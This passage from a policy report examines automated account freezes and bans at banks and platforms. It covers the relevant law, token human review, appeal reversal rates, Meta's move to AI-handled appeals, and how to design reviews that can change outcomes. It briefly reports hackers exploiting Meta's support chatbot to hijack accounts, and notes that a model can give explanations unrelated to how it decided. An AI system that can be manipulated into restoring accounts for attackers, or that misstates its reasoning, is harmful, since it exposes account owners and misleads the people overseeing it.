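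Social media and gambling accounts are not on California's list of significant decisions either. The list does cover suspending or dismissing workers, including independent contractors, so in California, too, a driver will have a clearer claim than a bank customer. Even for decisions on the list, a business can usually refuse to let people opt out of automated decisions if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn them.

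The table applies these rules to a freeze like Helen Marsh's.

| Whose account software freezes | Must a person decide first? | Can the customer or worker get a person afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| UK bank customer | Usually not | Yes, on request, normally within a month |
| EU bank customer | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, if the bank relies on a contract or consent |
| EU social media user | Only if the effect is serious and no exception applies | Yes, staff must supervise the answer to a complaint |
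| EU courier or driver | Yes | Yes, with an answer to a review request within two weeks |
| Californian bank customer | No | No general right |

### Do these laws reward token review?

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* describes two options for employers under the new UK rules, which apply equally to banks. A firm can accept that its decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards, or it can involve people meaningfully. If it involves people meaningfully, Article 22C no longer applies and the customer loses the rights it gives.

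Critics can fairly object that this gives firms a reason to add a person who changes nothing. If an employee clicks "approve" on each freeze and the firm says a person decided, the customer is worse off than if the firm had admitted to using software alone, because the account is still frozen and the customer has lost the right to a genuine review.

On paper, the law does not allow human review to be a formality. European regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement must not be "a token review", and the Amsterdam court rejected Uber's reviews on similar grounds. The UK statute now includes the word "meaningful". A firm whose staff approve every automated decision has broken the law if it withholds the safeguards.

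Customers can rarely prove that a reviewer didn't really make the decision, because they do not know how long the reviewer spent on the case, what the reviewer saw or how often reviewers reject a flag. The ICO expects firms to keep a record of how a person was involved, but that record looks much the same whether the reviewer considered the case or just clicked a button. French drivers complained about Uber in 2020, and the Dutch authority issued its fine in 2026, about four years after the period it covered. A fine that size may well deter other companies, but a bank that expected no investigation could save money for years by not reviewing cases properly.

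Firms may also honestly overestimate the human role in their reviews. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the regulator spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that many relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. Recruitment differs from banking, but in both a person can follow a score and sincerely believe they made the decision.

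The size of the reward depends on what the firm would otherwise have to do. The bank with 5,895 flagged accounts would need about 98 hours of staff time to give each flag a token one-minute review. If it instead automated the freezes openly and spent ten minutes reviewing each one that a customer contested, it would use less staff time as long as fewer than 10% of customers objected. At TikTok's appeal rate of about 5%, the reviews would take 49 hours.

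Where few customers object, a UK bank has little reason to pretend that a person made the decision. It can let software decide, send an automatic notice and wait for complaints. Customers with frozen accounts probably object more often than TikTok users do, which would make a token human review cheaper by comparison. An EU bank has more reason to pretend, because it cannot lawfully automate the freeze at all unless an exception applies. Having a person click "approve" may look like the only way to keep the system running.

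Under the UK's approach, people must request human review, so the right helps only those who know about it. According to PPC Land, a survey by the Dutch regulator found that nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for a person when an automated system makes a decision about them.

A stricter definition of "meaningful" would rule out some token reviews, but meeting it would still not show that a review improves decisions. With some training, the participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment might have met all of the ICO's conditions, yet they made the model's predictions slightly worse. The legal test is how a person took part, so a firm could comply fully even if its reviewers caught few mistakes.

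Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by attaching rights to the restriction itself, whoever or whatever decided on it. Under the Digital Services Act, a user can complain whether a person or software suspended the account. The Platform Work Directive gives workers a right to an explanation even of decisions that software only supported. In the UK, a bank customer can take a freeze to the Financial Ombudsman Service without proving that it was automated. A firm can't escape any of these rights by adding a token human review.

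## What must an appeal offer, and can a machine hear it?

An appeal lets a customer add evidence that the firm did not have when it restricted the account. Helen Marsh's receipt was such evidence, and a second check of her file on Friday night would not have found it.

An appeal should also lead to a fresh decision on whether the account should be restricted now, given everything both sides know, and not only a review of whether the firm had good reason to act at the time. This is because a firm can make a reasonable mistake that the customer still needs someone to correct.

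Successful appeals also give the firm a record of its errors. If thirty people in a month get their accounts back by proving that they had just sold a vehicle, the bank can change the rule that flagged them. Prior review produces a record too, but only of the mistakes that staff can recognise without the customer's help.

### What the customer needs in order to appeal

Customers need notice of the restriction, specific reasons, a way to appeal without using the locked account, a deadline for the answer, and a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision and repair the damage.

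A reason for closing an account is specific enough if the customer can answer it. In 2025 Meta closed six accounts belonging to Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the US. It accused her of sharing child exploitation material. She searched the group's photo archive for whatever had set off the software and found nothing, according to 凤凰网's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times investigation. Hackers had taken over her accounts, and she could have explained this at once if Meta had told her when the offending post went up and where the person who posted it had logged in.

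Many of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board about Meta's account closures said they did not understand why they had lost their accounts, and some could not appeal. Appeals Centre Europe's *Digital Services Act User Support Guide* tells users to start an appeal by logging into the suspended account, but users cannot log in if a hijacker has changed their password. A bank creates the same problem if customers can appeal only through the app it has blocked.

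How quickly a customer needs an answer depends on what the account is for. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the organisers could not use the account for several hours after it reappeared. Meta admitted that its automated protections had made a mistake. The answer came the same day, which is quick by most standards, but it was too late for that day's events.

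Meta can arrange faster reviews. That month it told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Offering this to everyone would cost far more, but a business that depends on its account may need it almost as much.

To repair the damage, a firm must keep the customer's data until the appeal is over. It should also remove the violation from the customer's record, or the account could be closed again after the next minor one. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Romanian user whom TikTok had wrongly suspended for hate speech. The remedy included cancelling the strike, and TikTok agreed.

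The Oversight Board wants platforms to let users give written reasons for an appeal and to tell them what part automation played in the decision. Users who can only press a button to appeal cannot add any evidence. But the Board made no formal recommendations in the case (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*), and Meta has promised to respond publicly only to formal recommendations.

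### Britain's rules on closing an account

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) require UK banks to give at least 90 days' notice before closing an account under a contract made on or after 28 April 2026. Banks must also give an explanation "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision, and tell the customer how to complain, including to the Financial Ombudsman Service. For older contracts, the minimum notice is still two months, and the general rules do not require an explanation.

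The Treasury thought two months' notice was too short for people and businesses to find another bank. It expects the longer notice period to cost firms £76.1 million over ten years (*Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination)*, 2025).

The exceptions cover many of the cases in which software flags an account.

| Why the bank is closing the account | What it owes the customer |
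|---|---|
| Any reason not listed below | 90 days' notice and a specific explanation |
| The customer harassed or threatened staff, or gave false information without which the bank would have refused the account | A specific explanation without delay, but no minimum notice |
| The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect a link between the account and serious crime | Neither |
| The bank cannot complete its required checks on the customer | Neither |
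| The bank reasonably believes that the customer's trade involves an offence and used the account | Neither |
| Immigration law, a regulator or the government requires the closure | Neither |

Any conflicting legal duty, such as the ban on tipping off, also overrides the duty to explain.

Serious crime includes fraud and money laundering. An earlier draft required banks to have a reasonable belief that the customer was involved. Banks objected that this standard was too hard to meet, and the Treasury lowered it to reasonable grounds for suspicion. The regulations do not specify whether a high fraud score is enough. If it is, a customer like Helen Marsh could lose a new account without notice or explanation because of a pattern that software found.

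The rules better protect customers whom a bank simply no longer wants. None of the exceptions covers credit risk or damage to the bank's reputation, according to DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025). A bank that drops a lawful but controversial business must therefore explain why, unless the business is large enough to be allowed to waive this protection and has done so. But the rules apply only when a bank ends the contract, and a freeze leaves it in place. A customer can therefore lose the use of an account for weeks without the notice or explanation that a closure would require.

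### Evidence the customer cannot see

HSBC closed Mr L's account with immediate effect in June 2023 and refused to tell him why. He complained in early 2025. In decision *DRN-5706272*, the Financial Ombudsman Service accepted the bank's reasons in confidence, as its rules allow, and rejected the complaint. The ombudsman described the evidence only as relating to account activity, HSBC's controls and the bank's risk assessment, and acknowledged that Mr L could not respond to it.

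Mr L could guess at some of it. Large cash deposits had arrived in the account and quickly moved to an account he held elsewhere. He said they were casino winnings from a time when he had a gambling addiction and serious health problems after an accident. He had not told HSBC any of this before it closed the account.

The ombudsman did not doubt that Mr L had been going through a very hard time, but concluded that HSBC could not have acted unfairly by ignoring facts it did not have. Under that approach, new evidence can explain what happened without changing the result. Someone deciding the case afresh would have considered whether HSBC should offer Mr L an account now that it knew where he said the cash came from. They might still have refused. The ombudsman noted that an account for receiving gambling winnings may not have been good for Mr L, and that he seemed to have other accounts.

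An ombudsman who sees the secret evidence can at least reject a closure based on prejudice or an obvious mistake. But some mistakes are obvious only to the customer. If HSBC's file had contained a wrong label like the one on Atilio Andrade's business, the ombudsman would probably have believed it, just as the bank did.

Banks can reduce this problem by asking questions before they decide. Asking a customer where cash came from reveals little about a bank's controls, and it would have given Mr L a chance to mention the casino. The ombudsman found that HSBC was free to contact him but did not have to.

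Under the new rules, a bank in HSBC's position would have to show that one of the exceptions applied. The ombudsman wrote that a bank may end a relationship without robust evidence that the customer did anything wrong. In some of those closures, the bank may not have reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, and the customer would then be entitled to an explanation under the new rules.

### How often platforms reverse their decisions

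The largest online platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39.1%) of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved in the EU between July and December 2025. Maynard calculated this in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* from the reports that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the results, so the rate with Google Search included could be anywhere from 28% to 56%. Over the Act's first two years, platforms reversed about 30% of 165 million contested decisions, according to the European Commission figure cited in Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

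Reversal rates vary greatly between companies. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions it reviewed after complaints, TikTok 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. A high rate can mean that the first decisions were poor or that the company is generous on appeal. A low rate can mean that the first decisions were good or that reviewers seldom correct the bad ones.

These totals combine accounts with posts, product listings and other content, as do some companies' own reports. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals in the same six months, according to its *Appeals by Reporters*. That was 42% of all the appeals it received, or 47% excluding duplicates, but the report does not separate suspended accounts from removed posts.

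Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies to which EU users can take a dispute with a platform, does separate them. In the year to March 2026 it made more than 10,200 decisions, and it had seen the disputed content in nearly 3,000 of those cases.

| What the user challenged | Decisions after seeing the content | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
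| Removal of content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove someone else's content | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The centre's overall figure of 59% therefore mostly reflects complaints that platforms had removed too little. It reveals almost nothing about wrongly suspended accounts.

The 35% figure is also hard to interpret because platforms rarely supplied the evidence. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100. Meta may have found this content easiest to supply in the clearest cases, which would make the suspensions look more accurate than they were. The centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but platforms had banned most of these accounts under their policies on accounts themselves. If a platform suspended someone over a suspicious network of accounts, for example, there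 may be no single post to send.

If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre can rule in the user's favour by default, without anyone examining the case. It did so 7,378 times, mainly in account cases. The centre's decisions are not binding, so a user can win and remain locked out, and platforms often do not report whether they have complied.

Default decisions probably also explain why, in Maynard's analysis, independent bodies decided 85.5% of disputes against the platforms in late 2025, more than twice the rate at which platforms reversed themselves. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may reach these bodies, or that platforms may judge their own decisions too leniently. But platforms lost 59% of the centre's cases when it saw the content, and 88% of all its cases if default decisions count as losses.

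### Who never appeals

EU users took 14,989 disputes to independent bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Many people do not know these bodies exist. Appeals Centre Europe says platforms have made no progress in telling users about them, although the law requires it.

Other people know about the process but can't use it. The centre does not accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. An EU user in Rodney's position would have been excluded on both grounds, although few people need an independent review more. The centre can review content in most of the languages spoken in the EU, but users must fill in its forms in one of seven. Its decisions take 65 days on average, which is too long for someone who earns a living through the account.

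Platforms can also temporarily stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly make clearly unfounded ones. YouTube reported about 1.5 million such suspensions in six months. It needs some way to deal with people who flood the system, but an honest user who has already lost two appeals might hesitate to make a third.

Criminals who expect to lose may not appeal, which raises the reversal rate. Honest customers who give up or open another account are not counted in it. The reversal rate therefore cannot show what share of all restricted customers were innocent.

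### Meta's appeals in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would give more decisions to advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said people would keep "a key role" in the most critical decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts. It also introduced an AI support assistant to answer users' questions at any hour.

By June, Meta was using large language models instead of people to handle about half of its review requests, according to Wallace, who cites the Financial Times. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of these requests for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports an insider's warning that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast change.

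One night in March, Camille Hanson woke to a notice that Meta was going to delete the accounts she and her husband used to teach English, which had nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, it replied, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Her appeal was handled automatically, according to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026).

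The Hansons live in Portugal, so EU law entitled them to have staff supervise the decision on their complaint. They could also have gone to an independent body, even if Meta's reply suggested otherwise. But Meta rarely supplied content in account cases, so they would probably have received a default decision and stayed locked out.

Meta restored the accounts and apologised after The New York Times asked about them. It also restored the account of Rodney, who had previously sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. Roberto Suarez, who had more than 500,000 Instagram followers, got his account back but lost it again a few weeks later over an alleged copyright violation, which he denied. He regained it soon after the newspaper asked about the second suspension.

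In September, Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a Facebook account with 20 years of memories and could reach only AI chatbots (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*). SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), relaying a CBC report, adds that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she thought included human support, and got another chatbot. Meta told her only that the account did not follow its rules. She suspects a hacker, but Meta has not confirmed this, so it isn't clear whether the closure was a mistake.

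More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told The New York Times that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That is a fair defence of the new models on the bans, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed.

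The claim may well be true, but according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), it comes from internal tests, and the figures are averages. An average over all decisions depends mostly on the easy ones, while appeals include a much larger share of hard ones. Suppose human reviewers and an AI system decide the same 10,000 easy cases and 500 hard ones. The reviewers get 2% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones wrong, which is 300 mistakes. The AI system gets 1% of the easy cases and about 32% of the hard ones wrong, which is 261. It makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 61% more in the hard cases.

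These numbers are invented, and the AI system could just as well be better at both. Meta would have to publish results for contested cases to settle the question.

The result also depends on what counts as a mistake. Meta investigated the five accounts and concluded that it had wrongly banned two, including Hanson's, and had banned one for good reason. Hackers had taken over the other two, including Rodney's. Meta said it was right to ban those because the hackers had broken its child safety rules, according to 凤凰网. Closing a hijacked account can protect other people, but a test that counts Rodney's ban as correct would not count the months in which Rodney could not get the account back.

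A test might also compare AI and human reviewers on the same posts without showing either the user's explanation. That would be a reasonable way to compare first decisions, but it could not show which was better at hearing appeals, because the explanation is often the most important evidence in an appeal.

Averages over time have a similar weakness. Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram. Most of that content was never in question, so someone whose post has disappeared would learn more from the share of removals that were mistakes. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, thought it might have been 10% to 20% in December 2024, according to SmarterArticles. The precision of 91% to 92% that Meta reported for the first half of 2026 implies 8% to 9%. The company also disclosed that a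 bug had more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. The bug barely changed the average, but the people it caught needed an appeal that would not repeat the error.

### Should software decide appeals?

Software could give many customers a better appeal than they get now. Meta says its support assistant usually responds in under five seconds, at any hour. A language model can read a long contract, a bank statement and a full login history, while a person with ten minutes has to choose what to read. Meta also says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before.

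Connecting scattered facts could have helped Rodney. Meta describes an AI system that stopped an account takeover by combining a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which would have looked harmless to a human reviewer. Rodney lives in Atlanta, and shortly before she lost her accounts, Meta warned her about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore. An appeal system that checked those warnings might have solved her case in seconds.

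Software can also be more consistent than people, who often disagree about similar cases, as the Texas magistrates did. A model that applies the same standard to everyone makes the result depend less on who reviews the case. It also lacks the career worries that can lead an investigator to uphold a doubtful restriction, though the firm may have trained it to be cautious.

Consistency does harm if the appeal repeats the original mistake. Suppose software wrongly closes 100 accounts and all the owners appeal. A human reviewer who misses a fifth of such mistakes, whatever their cause, would leave 20 accounts closed. The same software checking the same records again would leave nearly all 100 closed, even if it is very accurate on average.

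A different model would help, especially if it considered the customer's evidence. Human reviewers can also make the same errors as the software, as Google's did when they rejected the explanations of the fathers who had photographed their sons for a doctor. Heise reports that Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so the models may have learned the reviewers' habits, including any reluctance to believe users. As people decide fewer appeals, Meta will also have fewer new human decisions to use in correcting the models.

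An appeal system that can restore accounts is also a target for criminals. In May 2026, hackers exploited Meta's customer service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. People can be tricked too, but a trick that works on software can work thousands of times before anyone notices. Firms therefore have a reason to limit what a chatbot can do, but if they limit it too much, it will answer customers immediately without being able to help them, as happened to Ault.

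It is also harder to hold anyone responsible for an automated refusal. The firm is legally accountable whoever or whatever made the decision. But in practice, a manager can ask an employee why they rejected Hanson's appeal, and the employee may remember something that never went into the file. A model, like a person, can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. If software handles both the ban and the appeal, nobody at the company may ever learn about the case.

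Many customers want a person to hear them. If the firm is about to take away something important, they can reasonably expect someone to consider their argument and accept responsibility for refusing it. An anonymous moderator who spends a minute on the file hardly meets that expectation. Someone like Ault might well rather deal with software that could restore her account than with a person who could only apologise.

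Firms could let software grant appeals but require a person to decide before a closure becomes permanent. Customers with a simple receipt would then get a quick answer. If software granted 39% of appeals, roughly the average reversal rate on the largest platforms, people would have to read the other 61%. At YouTube's rate they would read about 90%, so the software might not reduce their work much. Firms would also need to verify a customer's identity before restoring a hijacked account, and to check some successful appeals for fraud.

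One weakness of this arrangement is that the human reviewer would see only appeals that the software had declined to grant, and might assume that it had good reason. Meta's promise of "a key role" for people could mean that an employee reads every appeal against a disabled account, or that employees design and test the system that rejects those appeals.

Secrecy makes automated appeals riskier for banks. To test a customer's explanation properly, the software must use information about what the bank suspects without revealing it. A criminal could open several accounts, appeal each restriction with a slightly different story, and use the answers to work out which signals the bank looks for. An employee might notice that the stories were similar, but software that compared all the appeals might detect this sooner.

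## How is a review built so that it can change the outcome?

Suppose Helen Marsh's bank had not lifted the freeze on Tuesday, and its software had proposed closing her account permanently. A workable review of that proposal would have six steps, starting with the case file and ending with a second reviewer.

### The case file and the question

The reviewer's file contains a year of statements, any earlier flags, the dates of the customer's regular bills and any papers she has sent. The bank marks the payments that need explaining but leaves out the fraud score and the proposal to close the account. It also mixes some ordinary accounts into the queue, so reviewers cannot assume that every file is about a suspect.

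Software can do some of the preparation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests automating checks that require no judgement. For example, software could confirm that the amount on the receipt matches the deposit and leave the reviewer to consider whether the sale makes sense.

With a full file, the reviewer no longer depends on the few facts that led to the flag. The best evidence on well-informed reviewers comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in a US county, where teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. All the teams had the caller's allegations and the family's records. For randomly chosen families, they could also consult a risk score based on the family's history. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated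 no more families overall.

The teams used their own judgment alongside the score. Their notes suggest that the score prompted them to consider facts it did not cover, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. But every team had a full file, so the trial shows that a score can help well-informed people, not how much the file itself contributed.

The reviewer then asks Helen Marsh what the £6,500 was for and who she was trying to pay. She can answer in the app, by phone or at a branch, and the bank tells her what proof it accepts and when it will decide.

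Asking customers questions can bring out facts missing from a firm's records, such as the casino winnings Mr L mentioned only after HSBC had closed his account. No published trial seems to have measured how many wrongful closures such questions prevent. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, describes an Austrian ruling in which discussing results with the people affected helped show that decisions were not solely automated. The ruling gives firms a legal reason to ask, but it is not evidence that asking reduces errors.

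### A first judgement before the score

Helen Marsh sends the receipt, and the reviewer records a provisional decision before the screen shows the score and the proposed closure. The reviewer can still change the decision after seeing them, but the first one stays on record.

Judging a case before seeing the software's answer makes it harder to read the evidence in a way that fits that answer. Yan (2026) tested this order with student teachers in China in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the student teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer was correct if both choices matched those of an expert panel. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer, while another saw the recommendation first. Yan deliberately made half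 of the recommendations misleading.

When the advice was misleading, 53.5% of final answers were correct in the group that judged first, compared with 37.3% in the other group. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The value of judging first therefore depends on how often the software is wrong. If both differences carried over to another task, judging first would improve accuracy whenever more than about 6% of the advice was wrong. At the bank with 5,895 flagged accounts, about 85% of the flags are wrong. The 6% figure is rough because the experiment was too small to rule out a larger loss when the advice is correct.

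Delaying the software's answer until the reviewer has made a judgment brings less gain when the software is seldom wrong. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI system that was right 92.5% of the time. In three experiments, delaying some or all of the system's help did not significantly improve overall accuracy. In one of them, participants judged first, saw the system's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and were right about 93% of the time. In about a quarter of the cases the system got wrong, the participant had made the same mistake and so received no warning. A bank should therefore audit some of the cases in which its reviewer and its software agree.

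Other prompts to think first have had mixed results. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The prompts reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that such prompts have also made people rely less on correct advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three prompts failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. Recording a provisional decision may take only a minute, so it is worth trying, but each bank should test it on its own reviewers.

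### A milder restriction, with reasons

The reviewer next chooses from six options: no action, a hold on one payment, a limit on payments to new people, a freeze that still lets wages in and bills out, closure with notice, or immediate closure. If the reviewer doubts Helen Marsh's receipt, the bank can hold the transfer to her brother while someone contacts the buyer's bank, and she can still use the rest of her money.

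The CFPB's order to Wells Fargo suggests that narrower restrictions are workable, but it is harder to know how much fraud gets past them. A bank can find out by recording its losses under each kind of restriction.

The reviewer gives written reasons for the decision, including why the next milder option would not be enough. The bank should require reasons both for clearing an account and for upholding a closure, so that neither is the easier choice. A good reason has to distinguish criminals from honest customers. "Large payment from a stranger" is not a good reason, because it also applies to a customer who has sold a van privately.

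Asking people why an AI suggestion might be wrong has reduced overreliance in earlier research, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), but people often found the most effective prompts frustrating. If a form has too many compulsory boxes, reviewers may paste in standard sentences. One question about how the customer could be innocent, asked only before a serious restriction, might work better.

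The software can give reasons too, but they help only if the reviewer can check them easily. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task unaided. For example, a reviewer can quickly confirm that a payee also received money from three accounts closed for fraud, but would find a list of forty signals and their weights much harder to check.

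### A second reviewer for closures

If the first reviewer still recommends permanent closure, a second person reads the file without seeing that recommendation. This guards against one reviewer's habits and mistakes, which can lead reviewers to disagree, as the Texas magistrates did.

Suppose two reviewers each wrongly uphold 10% of the closures proposed against honest customers and wrongly reject 20% of those proposed against criminals. If the bank closes an account only when both uphold the closure, and their mistakes are independent, it will close 1% of the honest customers' accounts under review and fail to close 36% of the criminals'. When the reviewers disagree, the bank should therefore usually apply a milder restriction.

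The 1% is optimistic, because two reviewers who both lack the receipt will probably make the same mistake. Their mistakes will overlap even more if one can see the other's answer. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which an AI system gave doctors either a first or a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second, and 3% when it went first. People copy answers too. In Yan's experiment, those who saw misleading advice first reproduced it completely 47% of the time.

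The EU's AI Act has a similar safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. According to Shoosmiths, two competent people must independently review an identification before anyone acts on it.

A gambling operator can use the same steps with different questions. After an overnight block, an employee phones the customer and asks whether they can afford their losses, whether they feel in control and whether they would play elsewhere. The milder options are deposit limits and breaks from play. Since lifting a block can do as much harm as closing the account, the second reviewer should also see some of the cases in which the first reviewer let a customer with heavy losses keep gambling.

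### Time, authority and pay

Little public information exists on how long account reviews take, so Zeimarani and colleagues assumed a median of six minutes per case in their simulation. A closure review like Helen Marsh's might take an hour of staff time spread over several days, with most of those days spent waiting for her answer. Banks should set separate targets for staff time and waiting time, because a reviewer who has to finish each case in one sitting cannot wait for a receipt.

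Different cases also need different amounts of time. The simulation was based on the assumption that analysts catch 85% of payments from hijacked accounts but only 55% of scam payments the victim authorised. If real analysts are similar, a single time limit would suit hijackings better than scams. More time may not reduce automation bias, though. Rosbach and colleagues note that findings conflict on whether time pressure makes it worse.

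Reviewers need the authority to release money without asking a supervisor. In Allegheny County, screeners needed approval to override the label that made an investigation the default. A bank should do the reverse and require a second signature to close an account.

Training should cover the software's known mistakes, such as flagging people who have just sold a house or a vehicle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping people form accurate expectations of how a system performs. General warnings are probably not enough, since the students in Skitka's study expected their computer aid to make mistakes and still followed it. Reviewers can instead practise on old cases and learn which document would have revealed each error.

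Reviewers' performance targets can undo the rest of the review's design. If a bank measures cases per hour, it rewards whichever decision takes less work, which is often to leave the restriction in place. If it counts only missed fraud, it encourages the caution that Mariola Marzouk described. It is fairer to check a random sample of each reviewer's decisions and count both wrongful restrictions and missed fraud. A reversal based on evidence the reviewer could not have obtained should not count against them. There seems to be little published research on how pay affects account reviewers.

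Review work can also be dull. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight university tutors who checked an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their corrections mattered. A filter that let them choose conversations made the task more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases gave them a sense of community. But they still doubted that they made a difference, and the university had used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The tutors had to review only five conversations a week, so a bank's reviewers may find the work much duller. A bank can at least tell its reviewers how their cases ended and which rules it changed as a result.

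Most firms that use AI say they check its outputs. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites research in which 84% of such firms reported some checking, 67% significant checking and 2% no oversight. Financial firms described 2% of their uses of automated decision-making as fully autonomous. These figures do not show how long the checks took or how often they changed a decision.

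The assessment estimates that reading the new guidance will cost £111 per organisation. It gives no figure for employing reviewers, partly because it counts only the costs that the guidance adds to those the law already imposes. Reviewers are likely to cost far more. At £10 a review, the bank with 5,895 flags would spend about £59,000 to check each one once.

### When there are too many cases

Suppose 600 cases arrive on a day when the team can properly review 400. If reviewers rush through all 600, they will make more mistakes, and nobody will have chosen which cases get less attention. The bank should decide in advance what happens to the 200 cases the team can't properly review.

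The table shows the expected cost of each unreviewed action. As in the freeze example, a freeze costs an honest customer £400 and misuse costs £1,000. A hold on one payment is assumed to cost an honest customer £100 and to prevent half of the loss from misuse.

| Chance of misuse | Leave open | Hold one payment | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £100 | £140 | £360 |
| 30% | £300 | £220 | £280 |
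| 60% | £600 | £340 | £160 |

The bank should raise the threshold so that accounts with a 10% chance of misuse stay open without a review. It can hold a payment at 30% and freeze the account at 60%, if the freeze has an early review and an expiry date. It should not make any closure permanent until reviewers are available. Bank of America did roughly the opposite in 2020, when it stopped detailed reviews and kept freezing accounts.

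If the queue stays too long for weeks, the bank needs more reviewers or fewer flags. In the simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, the standard team was large enough that analysts were busy only 80% of the time, which left some room for sudden increases in flags.

Managers may also be tempted to cancel audits when staff are busy. But under Deng's method, a firm without recent audits can no longer justify letting software decide, so people have to review even more cases.

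### The overturn rate and the error rate

Suppose a bank imposes 10,000 restrictions in a year. Customers appeal 500 and the bank reverses 200, so the overturn rate is 40%. The error rate across all 10,000 restrictions could be much lower or higher. It would be 2% if the 200 reversed restrictions were the only mistakes, and 97% if the 9,500 that nobody appealed were mistakes too.

A random audit can narrow this down. The bank picks 400 of the 10,000 restrictions by chance, investigates them thoroughly and finds that 60 were wrong, or 15%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

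1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. The bank therefore probably restricted between 1,150 and 1,850 customers wrongly, and appeals helped at most 200 of them. To halve the margin, it would have to audit four times as many cases.

The margin of error allows for chance in choosing the sample but not for auditors' mistakes. If auditors find a wrongful restriction rate of 15% but recognise only three quarters of the wrongful restrictions, the true rate is 20%, which is outside the margin. Auditors who only reread the original file will miss the same facts as the first reviewer, so auditors should also contact customers and look for new evidence.

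A gambling operator first has to define a wrongful block, because a receipt can't show whether a block was wrong. It might count a block as wrong if the customer could comfortably afford the losses and showed no distress when staff called. It should also record whether a justified block did harm, for example by leading the customer to gamble on an unlicensed site.

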